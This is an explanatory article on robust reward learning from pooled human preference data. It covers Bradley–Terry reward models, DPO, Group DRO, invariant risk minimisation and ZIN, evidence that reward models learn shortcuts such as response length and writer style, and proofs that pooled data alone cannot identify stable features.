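# Robust reward learning from preference data without environment or group labels

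## What does it mean for a reward model to be robust, and what do labels normally provide?

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses a language model might write. Developers train it on human choices so that the responses people prefer score higher. Robust reward learning means trying to make those scores right for every kind of prompt, response and person, including kinds that are rare in the training data. The usual methods need a label on each training example that records which source, population or condition it came from. Preference datasets often lack these labels because the people who assembled the data mixed several sources together.

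Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, each with a prompt, a response that a person chose and one that the person rejected, and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of a larger toolkit, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Human preferences still matter for what no program can check, such as tone, tact or how much to explain.

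### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality r, and that people choose between responses A and B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The model's predicted preference depends only on the margin Δ, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. A margin of 0 gives the chosen response a 50% chance of winning, and a margin of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of −log σ(Δ) over all comparisons. The slope of −log σ(Δ) has size 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.9 at Δ = −2.2 and 0.1 at Δ = +2.2, so a comparison that the model gets badly wrong affects the parameters much more than one it already gets right.

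Lambert explains that the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Training normally makes one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. The scores have no absolute meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

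### From a score to a language model

The reinforcement-learning step trains the language model, π, to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y a response that π writes, and π_ref a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the price: the reward model is accurate only on responses like the ones people compared, and the penalty keeps π near them.

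The exact solution to this problem multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, the solution favors the higher-reward one at odds of exp(Δ/β) to 1. No one can compute the rescaling factor Z(x), because it sums over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting π a little at a time.

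Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues solved the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for the chosen and the rejected response, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains is a margin written entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

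Δ = β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

Substituting this Δ into −log σ(Δ) gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The reward model is now implicit, but the data and the form of the loss are unchanged, so DPO does not by itself remove a misleading pattern in the comparisons.

### Average risk and worst-group risk

Risk is expected loss. When the data are divided into groups, L(g) is the average loss on group g. Average risk is the mean of the L(g) values, weighted by each group's share of the data, and worst-group risk is the largest L(g). Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average risk.

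A reward model's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on one group. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons, the better response is the longer one in 900 and the shorter one in 100. A reward model that always scores the longer response higher is 100% accurate on the first group and 0% accurate on the second, but 90% accurate overall.

Suppose for simplicity that this model gives every pair a margin of the same size, in favour of the longer response. The average loss is lowest when that margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. At that point, each of the 900 easy comparisons contributes a gradient of size 0.1 towards a larger margin, and each of the 100 misranked comparisons contributes 0.9 towards a smaller one. The totals cancel, so training stops with all 100 still misranked.

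Adding a better feature may not fix the model. Suppose the network can also detect whether a response answers the question, and this signal points to the preferred response in 80% of comparisons, regardless of the responses' length. Length then gives odds of 9 to 1 and the quality signal odds of 4 to 1, so the network follows length when the two conflict.

| Scoring rule | Average accuracy | Accuracy, longer is better | Accuracy, shorter is better | Average loss | Largest group loss |
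|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| Length and quality, fitted by ordinary training | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Quality only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training uses the quality signal and lowers the average loss, but no ranking changes. Length here is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the preferred response in the training data but is not why people prefer it. Real reward models learn to reward length, and the next step magnifies whatever they learn. With β = 0.5, the length-only model turns even odds between a short and a long response into odds of 81 to 1 for the long one, including on prompts where the short one is better.

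The same gap appears in trained networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

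### What group labels make possible

Suppose each example does carry a group label. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) then replaces the average with the maximum:

minimise over models: max over g of L(g).

A maximum is awkward to optimise directly because the worst group keeps changing. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q(g), with the weights summing to one, and alternate between two updates. They first measure a group's loss L(g), multiply its weight by exp(η L(g)), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights. They then take an ordinary gradient step on the model, with each example's loss multiplied by its group's weight. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to DPO, with a correction for small groups being sampled less often.

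In the length example, the weights start at one half each and the model uses only length. The loss is 0.11 in the large group and 2.30 in the small one. With η = 1, chosen large to make the arithmetic easy to follow, the update multiplies the two weights by 1.11 and 10, and after rescaling the small group has 0.9 of the total weight. The model then relies less on length, the two losses move closer, and the weights shift back. They balance at one half each, where every comparison in the small group counts nine times as much as one in the large group. At those weights length favours the right response exactly half the time, so only the quality signal helps the model predict preferences. Average accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 80%.

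When Sagawa and colleagues let a network fit its training data perfectly, however, every group's training loss fell to nearly zero, leaving Group DRO almost no loss to reduce. On a set of celebrity faces, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with or without Group DRO. The method worked once they prevented a perfect fit by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. After tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on the birds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on the faces, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Fixed weights that made each group count equally did nearly as well on the images but scored 64.8% on the sentence task, below ordinary training.

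Those gains required labels both in the training objective and in deciding when to stop training. The researchers chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

Length is also an easy case, because anyone can count words and reconstruct the groups. Reconstructing them is much harder when nobody has thought of the shortcut, or when the data do not record which population each example comes from.

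### What environment labels make possible

Another kind of label records where a comparison came from, but not which shortcut to avoid. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate its use with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies in a way that a cow's shape does not. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for features for which the best predictor is the same in every environment, where an environment is one condition under which people collected data. Formally, it looks for a representation Φ and a predictor w on top of it that have low total risk, where w must be a best possible predictor from Φ in each environment separately.

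Applying the rule to the 1,000 comparisons requires splitting them by source. Suppose the longer response wins 475 of the 500 comparisons from source A and 425 of the 500 from source B, which still totals 900. The best margin for length is 2.94 in A and 1.73 in B, so no single predictor built on length is optimal in both. The best margin for the quality signal is 1.39 in both sources, so IRM keeps quality and drops length.

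Because the exact condition is hard to enforce, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Every score is multiplied by a number w, and the penalty depends on how steeply each environment's loss changes with w at w = 1. For a length-only model fitted to the whole pool, the slope is −0.11 in source A, where larger margins would reduce the loss, and +0.11 in source B, where smaller margins would. The penalty adds the squares of these slopes, so they don't cancel. In the pooled data, the slopes themselves add up to zero, which hides the problem. Machine-learning practice encourages this loss of information by shuffling data from different sources together, which Arjovsky and colleagues call "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us".

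With these labels, a model trained with group DRO would still rely mainly on length. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worse source, which for a length-based model is B, but even there length gives odds of 5.7 to 1, against 4 to 1 for quality. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under regularity conditions, a worst-environment solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks, and no weighting of A and B makes length uninformative. Group DRO needs groups in which the shortcut fails, whereas IRM can work with environments in which the shortcut mostly succeeds, provided that it does so to different degrees.

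That proviso matters because, as Zhao points out, a shortcut looks invariant if it happens to work equally well in every environment. If the longer response had won 450 times in each source, length would have passed the test. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theoretical guarantee also covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

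### A hidden right answer, or a real disagreement

So far the example assumes that one scoring rule is right for everybody and that length only obscures it. Discussions of robust reward models often concern a different problem, in which groups of people want different things and the majority's preferences prevail.

Suppose that 1,000 people compare the same detailed answer with the same brief one, and 700 prefer the detailed answer. A reward model that gives each answer a single score must use the same margin between them for everyone. Ordinary training sets this margin at 0.85 in favour of detail, for a loss of 0.36 on the majority and 1.20 on the minority. The worst-group objective sets it at zero, for a loss of 0.69 on both. This is fairer by that objective's standard, but the model no longer ranks either answer above the other for anyone. Better features of the responses can't fix this,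 because both groups compare the same responses, so the model needs information about who is asking. Ramesh and colleagues therefore add the group's identity to the prompt, so that the model can learn a different ranking for each group, and use the worst-group objective to keep large groups from dominating training.

Invariance is unsuitable here. If we treat the two populations as environments, the preference for shorter responses reverses between them, so IRM would discard it as unstable. A method that removes shortcuts can therefore remove a minority's actual preference.

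In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) separate the two problems in causal terms. The first arises when features of the responses almost always occur together. For instance, complete answers are seldom short, so it is hard to tell from the data whether people care about completeness or length. The second arises from differences between users. In a less obvious version of this problem, people write their own prompts and then judge the responses, so who they are affects both what they see and what they choose. For example, medical experts ask niche questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive, while other users ask simpler questions and might not like such answers. Correcting for this requires a record of the relevant facts about each user.

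Pooling the data removes the labels that both aims rely on. The shorter response might have won the 100 comparisons because brevity was better, because the people choosing consistently like short answers, or because they made mistakes. The pool can look the same in all three cases, and the Bradley–Terry loss treats them identically. Zhao warns that averaging over meaningful disagreement can erase the structure one wants to preserve.

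Researchers have proposed three kinds of substitute for the missing labels. The first infers environments by splitting the pool into artificial parts, often according to where an initial model succeeds and fails, and then applies an objective such as IRM or Group DRO to those parts. The second upweights errors by training a model in the ordinary way and then training again with extra weight on the comparisons it misranked. The third reweights adversarially, using no groups and training against the weighting of individual comparisons that gives the highest loss within a set limit.

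## What do reward models learn from pooled comparisons that fails elsewhere?

Real preference data, like the 1,000 invented comparisons in the previous section, contain features that help a reward model on its training data and mislead it elsewhere. The best evidence comes from two datasets whose collectors kept unusually full records. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on the text alone, then used the records to work out what the models had learned.

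### Measuring what a reward model memorises

One of the two datasets, PRISM, contains conversations between 21 language models and 1,396 people in 38 countries. In the opening turn, each person saw up to four responses from these models and scored them from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then wrote all the responses in later turns. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four responses in each turn, and people picked only their favourite. Verhoeven and colleagues used a balanced English-language subset of Community Alignment, from about 770 people in India and the United States. They got 57,900 comparisons from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment.

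They trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was absent from five. They kept all of one person's comparisons together, so that a model could not learn someone's taste from one conversation and apply it to the next. For every comparison they then computed

counterfactual memorisation = TM − TG.

TM (training memorisation) is the average probability that models trained on a comparison assign to the response the person chose. TG (testing generalisation) is the same average for models not trained on that comparison. Counterfactual memorisation is TM minus TG. If the 20 models trained on a comparison assign the chosen response an average probability of 0.95 and the other five assign it 0.40, counterfactual memorisation is 0.55. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, it is only 0.05, because training on the comparison made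 little difference.

The reward models had 1 billion parameters. A reduced version of the experiment with 3 billion gave strongly correlated values and the same conclusions, but results at these sizes are weak evidence about the largest reward models. Each model made three passes over the comparisons. Accuracy on unseen comparisons was highest after the first pass, at 65% on the PRISM dataset and 72% on Community Alignment, and had fallen to 63% and 69% after the third. The extra passes make memorisation easier to see, so a reward model trained for the usual single pass probably memorises less.

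To find out which comparisons the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated every response with 84 features, such as its length, emotional tone and whether it refused the request, and added the records about users and response models. They then trained a small neural network to predict TM, TG and counterfactual memorisation from these features, and estimated how much each kind of feature contributed to the predictions. On the PRISM dataset, the network explained 56% of the variation in TM and 39% in counterfactual memorisation. The researchers don't treat these associations as proof of cause.

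### What the models memorised

The models memorised mainly easy comparisons. The wider the gap between a person's ratings of two responses, the more confidently a model reproduced that person's choice after training on it. On unseen comparisons, a wide gap increased this confidence much less. Verhoeven and colleagues call this memorisation misallocated because a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise the subtle ones.

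That reading may be a little too harsh. On the PRISM dataset, the training loss included a term for the rating gap. The Community Alignment models were trained without such a term and showed the same pattern, but there the researchers had to estimate the strength of a preference from how often different people chose the same response. When people split evenly over a pair, a model with one score per response can't reproduce both choices, however much it memorises.

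In the PRISM dataset, the strongest determinant of memorisation was which language model had written the responses. Its average contribution was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the rating gap and 0.20 for length and complexity (only the relative sizes are meaningful). The training text did not name the writers, so the reward models must have used style to distinguish them. Style was a useful cue because people tended to like the same writers, and the reward models' ranking of the 21 writers closely matched the human one. When a usually popular writer lost a comparison, accuracy fell moderately on the training data and substantially on unseen data, because the reward models had memorised the exceptions in training but still scored the usually popular writers higher elsewhere.

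Community Alignment has only one response writer, so models can't use that shortcut there. But performance still dropped sharply on unseen comparisons from people who had not studied beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The biggest difference was that almost all of them joined in a second recruitment wave, run to include more people with less education. Because wave and education overlap almost completely, we can't tell from the data whether the models had learned something about these people or about how the second wave worked.

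Length mattered in both datasets, and most on unseen comparisons. On PRISM, length and complexity contributed 0.36 to the predictions of TG and 0.15 to those of TM. The models ranked unseen pairs correctly when the longer response was better, but had to memorise pairs in which the shorter one was preferred. In the most heavily memorised PRISM comparisons, the chosen response was often brief, sometimes a single word. The models also readily rewarded compliance and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

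After enough passes over the training data, a model can rank the exceptions to a shortcut correctly while still applying the shortcut to new comparisons. This makes the shortcut harder to detect from training errors. Similarly, in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with celebrity faces, the network fitted every group in training but still failed on the worst group in testing.

### Why these are unrecorded environments

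The PRISM dataset contains at least two environments. Opening turns can compare responses from different models, while later turns compare two responses from the same model. A model's style therefore predicts the choice in opening turns but not in later ones. Invariant risk minimisation relies on this kind of variation, and a developer who has the turn numbers and model names can split the data to expose it. But the Bradley–Terry loss does not need those records, and once someone drops them, style has a single average association with the choice across the pool, which ordinary training uses.

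The recruitment wave is also an environment, but using it is riskier. If people in the second wave simply want different answers, invariant risk minimisation would discard their preferences, whereas Group DRO, with the wave as its group label, would protect those preferences.

Without these records, ordinary testing also misses the problem. A random held-out sample of the PRISM dataset contains the same 21 response models as the training data, so a reward model can score well by ranking those models instead of their answers. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole response models or groups of users, but this requires metadata. Adding the missing labels later is also difficult. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), whose PRISM method is unrelated to the dataset, notes that shortcut annotations for preference data are often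 hard to acquire.

### The same shortcuts in other reward models

Other researchers have found similar shortcuts in reward models trained on other data, which strengthens the evidence from these two datasets. *CHARM* (2025) took the scores that five popular reward models gave to various language models and compared them with the language models' standing on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses. The scores mostly agreed with the standings, but the reward models systematically overrated some language models.

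Preference data favours longer responses only mildly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of comparisons across open preference datasets, but reward models learned a strong link between length and score. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a 60% share justifies a margin of only about 0.4 in favour of the longer response, which is enough to decide a comparison when the model barely detects the difference in quality.

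*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models directly by changing one of several features at a time, leaving the rest of the response alone, and comparing the models' choices with human ones. The models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. On vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs.

Developers can also overcorrect for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. All five showed a significant length effect, but in different directions. An older model favoured padding,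 while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised it and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty.

### How benchmarks expose the failures

*RewardBench* (2024) was one of the first public tests for reward models. It contains 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. The best models now exceed 95%, but high scores predict performance elsewhere only weakly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the language models trained using those reward models.

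In such tests, the better response often comes from a stronger language model, so a reward model can pass by recognising which model wrote the response. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had the same model, GPT-4o, write both responses for most of their 1,327 prompts. For chat, they inserted factual errors into good answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong solution. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each response so that it existed in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

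Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the richer style in the three easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in the three normal comparisons, and the plainer style in the three hard comparisons. A model that rewards length or formatting will therefore tend to choose the wrong response in the hard comparisons. In the chat section, for example, the concise right answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed wrong ones 406. The easy, normal and hard labels in effect supply the group labels that pooled training data lack, and for most models hard accuracy is the worst-group accuracy.

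In an example from Liu, Yao and colleagues, one reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48 and the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement" at 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

Of the 20 best models on RM-Bench in 2024, 13 did worse than chance (50%) in the hard setting. The top-ranked model scored 46.6% across that setting and only 28.4% on hard mathematics. One model had the opposite problem, scoring 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones.

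Those scores are no longer the best available. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human checking with automatic labelling to select 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million. An experimental version of their reward model also used the discarded comparisons, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Both versions used the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

| Reward model | Reported by | Easy | Normal | Hard |
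|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu, Yao and colleagues | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training on an older Skywork dataset | Wang and colleagues | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with the swapped comparisons | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

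So a reward model can do well in the hard setting without a robust training objective, if its developers have the resources to clean the data. Simply adding data did not help in an earlier experiment, where 12 million uncurated comparisons failed to improve on the initial model. Ordinary training on a widely used dataset can still produce a low score, such as the 42.4% that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. Even a good RM-Bench score doesn't rule out a shortcut, since Fein and colleagues found a length effect in five models, including the Skywork-Reward-V2 model that scored 86.5%.

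*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on something similar. The prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties, where several answers are equally good. Outside the ties section, a model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so random guessing is correct 25% of the time.

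Scores are about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, but much of that gap could come from the format, which requires a model to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

The top scores on RewardBench 2 have moved little since 2025. The experimental Skywork model averaged 86.5% that year, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0%, along with 91.5% on RM-Bench. Reward models remain weak on precise instructions. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports 55.0% in this category for its own method and 41.9% for the best model it compares against, while the experimental Skywork model had reached 67.8%.

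### How much of the error could a method without labels remove?

On RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues' ordinary model was right 70.6% of the time when styles matched and 42.4% of the time on hard comparisons, where style favoured the wrong answer. A method that removed all reliance on style and changed nothing else would bring accuracy to roughly 70.6% in every setting. Accuracy on hard comparisons would rise by 28 points, but the average would rise by less than four, because the model would lose accuracy on easy comparisons, where style favours the right answer. It would still get about 29% of comparisons wrong, for reasons that have little to do with style.

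Wang and colleagues recovered about half of those 28 points by reweighting the same training comparisons. Hard accuracy rose to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell to 73.6%. However, they chose the weights using the model's losses on the easy, normal and hard settings of RM-Bench itself, information that a pooled dataset does not contain.

At their best, the models in Verhoeven and colleagues' experiment still mispredicted people's actual choices in 35% of unseen PRISM comparisons. Some of those errors come from shortcuts, some from careless ratings and some from real disagreement between people. None of these studies separates the three, so none gives even a rough estimate of how much of the error a label-free method could remove.

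## Can a single pooled distribution show which patterns will hold elsewhere?

Without further assumptions, a single pooled distribution can't show which patterns will hold elsewhere. From a large enough pool, we can work out how often length, or any other feature, goes with the preferred response. But two different situations can produce exactly the same pool, and a reward model that works in one can fail in the other. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the extra data would look the same in both.

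### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose half the comparisons come from source A and half from source B, and a network can again detect both length and quality. A feature agrees with a comparison if it points to the response the person chose.

In one case, the "quality world," quality agrees in 80% of comparisons in both sources, while length agrees in 90% of A and 70% of B, so quality is stable and length is a shortcut. In the "length world," length agrees in 80% of comparisons in both sources, while quality agrees in 90% of A and 70% of B. People in this world want longer answers, and what the network detects as quality may be something like a polished opening that happens to be more common among the preferred responses in source A.

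Suppose also that the features are independent given the choice, so knowing whether quality agrees with the choice doesn't help predict whether length does. Then in the quality world both features agree with the choice in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of A and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of B, or 64% of the pool.

| Which features agree with the choice | Quality world, source A | Quality world, source B | Quality world, pooled | Length world, pooled |
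|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 56% | 64% | 64% |
| Quality only | 8% | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| Length only | 18% | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

The two pooled columns are identical, so an algorithm that uses only the pooled data has to treat both worlds alike.

Suppose the reward model is then used on a third source, where the shortcut agrees only 10% of the time. When length and quality point to the same response, the model picks it. When they conflict, it follows quality a fraction q of the time. Its accuracy is 10% + 70% × q in the quality world and 80% − 70% × q in the length world. The two accuracies add up to 90% whatever q is, so in at least one world the model is right 45% of the time or less, which is worse than guessing.

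Recording the source of each comparison would show which pattern holds across sources. In the quality world, the best margin for length is 2.20 in A and 0.85 in B, while the best margin for quality is 1.39 in both, so IRM would keep quality. In the length world, it would keep length.

### The general result

The problem also arises in cases that are less symmetrical than this example. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) define the stable features as the direct causes of the label, which here is the person's choice. They prove that any pooled distribution with stable and spurious features could also have arisen from a different process, in which at least one of those spurious features is stable.

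The proof generates the same pooled distribution by drawing the variables in a different order. In the quality world, quality influences the choice, and length is only correlated with the choice. In the alternative, we draw the lengths first, then the choice from its pooled distribution given the lengths, and then quality from its pooled distribution given both. This reproduces the pool exactly, but now length influences the choice, and quality is only correlated with it.

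Learning is still possible under the theorem, but the reason for trusting one feature over another has to come from outside the pool. It could come from prior knowledge that length is a poor guide, a network's tendency to learn some features first, or extra records about each comparison.

Lin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in two colours, using two versions of the task. In the first, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both training environments, while its colour matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour matches 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both versions have the same match rates, 75% for shape and 85% for colour. In the test data, the feature whose match rate varied between training environments matches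 the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF, which upweights errors | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

In both versions, EIIL relies on shape, and the other two methods without labels rely mainly on colour. EIIL matched IRM on the shape-stable version because its built-in bias towards shape happened to suit that task. Someone who ran only that version, which is a standard test for these methods, might wrongly conclude that EIIL had learned to find stable features without labels.

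### What extra information would be enough

Lin and colleagues propose a middle course between full environment labels and none. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z that someone has recorded with each example, such as the time or place at which a photograph was taken. It learns a function ρ(Z) that assigns each example to one of K environments, or divides it among them. It then looks for a representation Φ and a shared predictor w that minimise

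average loss + λ × (loss of w − loss of separate predictors, one per environment).

The bracket measures how much fitting a separate predictor in each environment would improve on the shared one. If Φ contains only stable features, separate predictors give no improvement. ρ is chosen to maximize the bracket, so that the resulting split best exposes any shortcut in Φ.

In the quality world, suppose ρ splits the data into sources A and B. A model that uses both quality and length has a pooled loss of 0.374, and fitting separate predictors for each source would reduce it by 0.024. A model that uses quality alone has a pooled loss of 0.500, which separate predictors would not reduce. Dropping length therefore raises the pooled loss by 0.126 but removes a penalty of 0.024 × λ, so it lowers the total objective once λ is above about 5.

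The method finds exactly the stable features if Z meets two conditions, which Lin and colleagues state in terms of H(Y | X), the lowest loss anyone could achieve when predicting the label Y from X:

- For every split, H(Y | stable features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | stable features). Once we know the stable features, Z must not help to predict the choice.
- For every spurious feature, some split makes H(Y | that feature, ρ(Z)) lower than H(Y | that feature) by at least a fixed amount. Z must be able to expose every shortcut.

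The proof also assumes that the network is flexible enough, that every feature carries some information the others lack, and that adding a feature to a shortcut doesn't hide the shortcut's instability. Under similar assumptions, both conditions are necessary for ZIN. If Z helps to predict the choice, ZIN can discard a stable feature, and if Z doesn't expose a shortcut, ZIN keeps it. Lin and colleagues prove these results for choosing from a list of known features, and they prove a related guarantee for linear combinations of those features. They don't prove one for general nonlinear networks such as reward models.

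An algorithm can't simply search the pool for the most revealing split, because Z must not help to predict the choice. If the split may depend on the choice, it can put every comparison that quality predicts correctly in one environment and every comparison that quality predicts incorrectly in another. Quality then agrees with the choice 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, so it looks like the worst shortcut in the data. The same thing can happen if the algorithm can assign each comparison individually, as EIIL does.

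This condition is hard to meet for preference data. Suppose Z records which company recruited the raters, and one company's raters were more careful. They might choose the higher-quality response 90% of the time, while the other raters do so 70% of the time. The method would then penalise quality because the raters differed in how careful they were.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that even when the environments are known, too little diversity between them makes it statistically impossible to recover the patterns that hold elsewhere. Its criterion requires that each spurious direction, including combinations of features, be exposed by at least one difference between environments. Two sources that differ in only one respect may therefore reveal one shortcut and leave others hidden.

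ZIN did well when Z was suitable. On synthetic data with a shortcut that weakened over time, ZIN used the time of each example and reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. IRM with the true environments reached 85.5%, ordinary training 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. The researchers also tested ZIN on detecting smiles in photographs, using data in which they had made smiling correlate with gender. They withheld the gender labels and supplied other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With one annotation, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with the gender labels.

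A third test shows that the choice of Z matters and that a method without extra information can succeed. The task was to classify land cover in satellite data from Africa after training on other continents. ZIN scored 66.1% using location, but only 62.5% using climate records, which help to predict land cover and so violate the condition on Z. Ordinary training scored 58.3%. EIIL scored 64.8% without any extra information. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its initial model having learned the shortcut, as the method requires, but a user could not have known beforehand from the pooled data that this would happen.

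### The same argument for graphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, reached a matching conclusion for graphs, which represent things such as molecules as nodes joined by links. The aim is to find the part of the graph that determines the label and ignore parts that tend to appear with it. Their example uses the same percentages as the one above. The stable part agrees with the label 80% of the time, and the spurious part agrees 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. They prove that two such sets of environments can have the same pooled distribution, and that any algorithm fails on at least one of the two sets.

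They then propose two assumptions that would rule such cases out. Variation sufficiency requires the link between each spurious part and the label to differ between at least two environments. Variation consistency requires the spurious part to be the better predictor in every environment or the worse one in every environment. The example violates variation consistency because length predicts the label better than quality does in source A and worse in source B.

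Chen and colleagues argue that variation consistency also resolves the digit example of Lin and colleagues, but on its own it doesn't seem to. Colour is the better predictor in every training environment in both versions of that task, so both satisfy the assumption, and the learner still needs information about whether the better predictor is the stable one. GALA, the method Chen and colleagues propose, gets this information from an assistant model that must be sensitive to the shortcut. Its guarantee depends on the shortcut behaving differently in the examples the assistant predicts correctly than in those it predicts incorrectly. This may often be true, but it is an extra assumption about the assistant.

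Their experiments compared ordinary training with three methods that infer environments. Averaged over eight realistic datasets, six of them about how strongly drug molecules bind to their targets, ordinary training scored 65.8, EIIL 64.1, GIL 63.7 and MoleOOD 61.8. None of the three methods consistently improved on ordinary training. GIL scored 83.3 against 81.5 for ordinary training on a dataset about the sentiment of sentences, but EIIL scored 12 points below ordinary training on one of the drug datasets.

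On synthetic graphs, where the researchers controlled the strength of each link, GIL averaged 64.5 and ordinary training averaged 61.8. The gain probably came from the network's design rather than from inferring environments, because ordinary training with an interpretable architecture averaged 64.6. MoleOOD averaged only 43.3.

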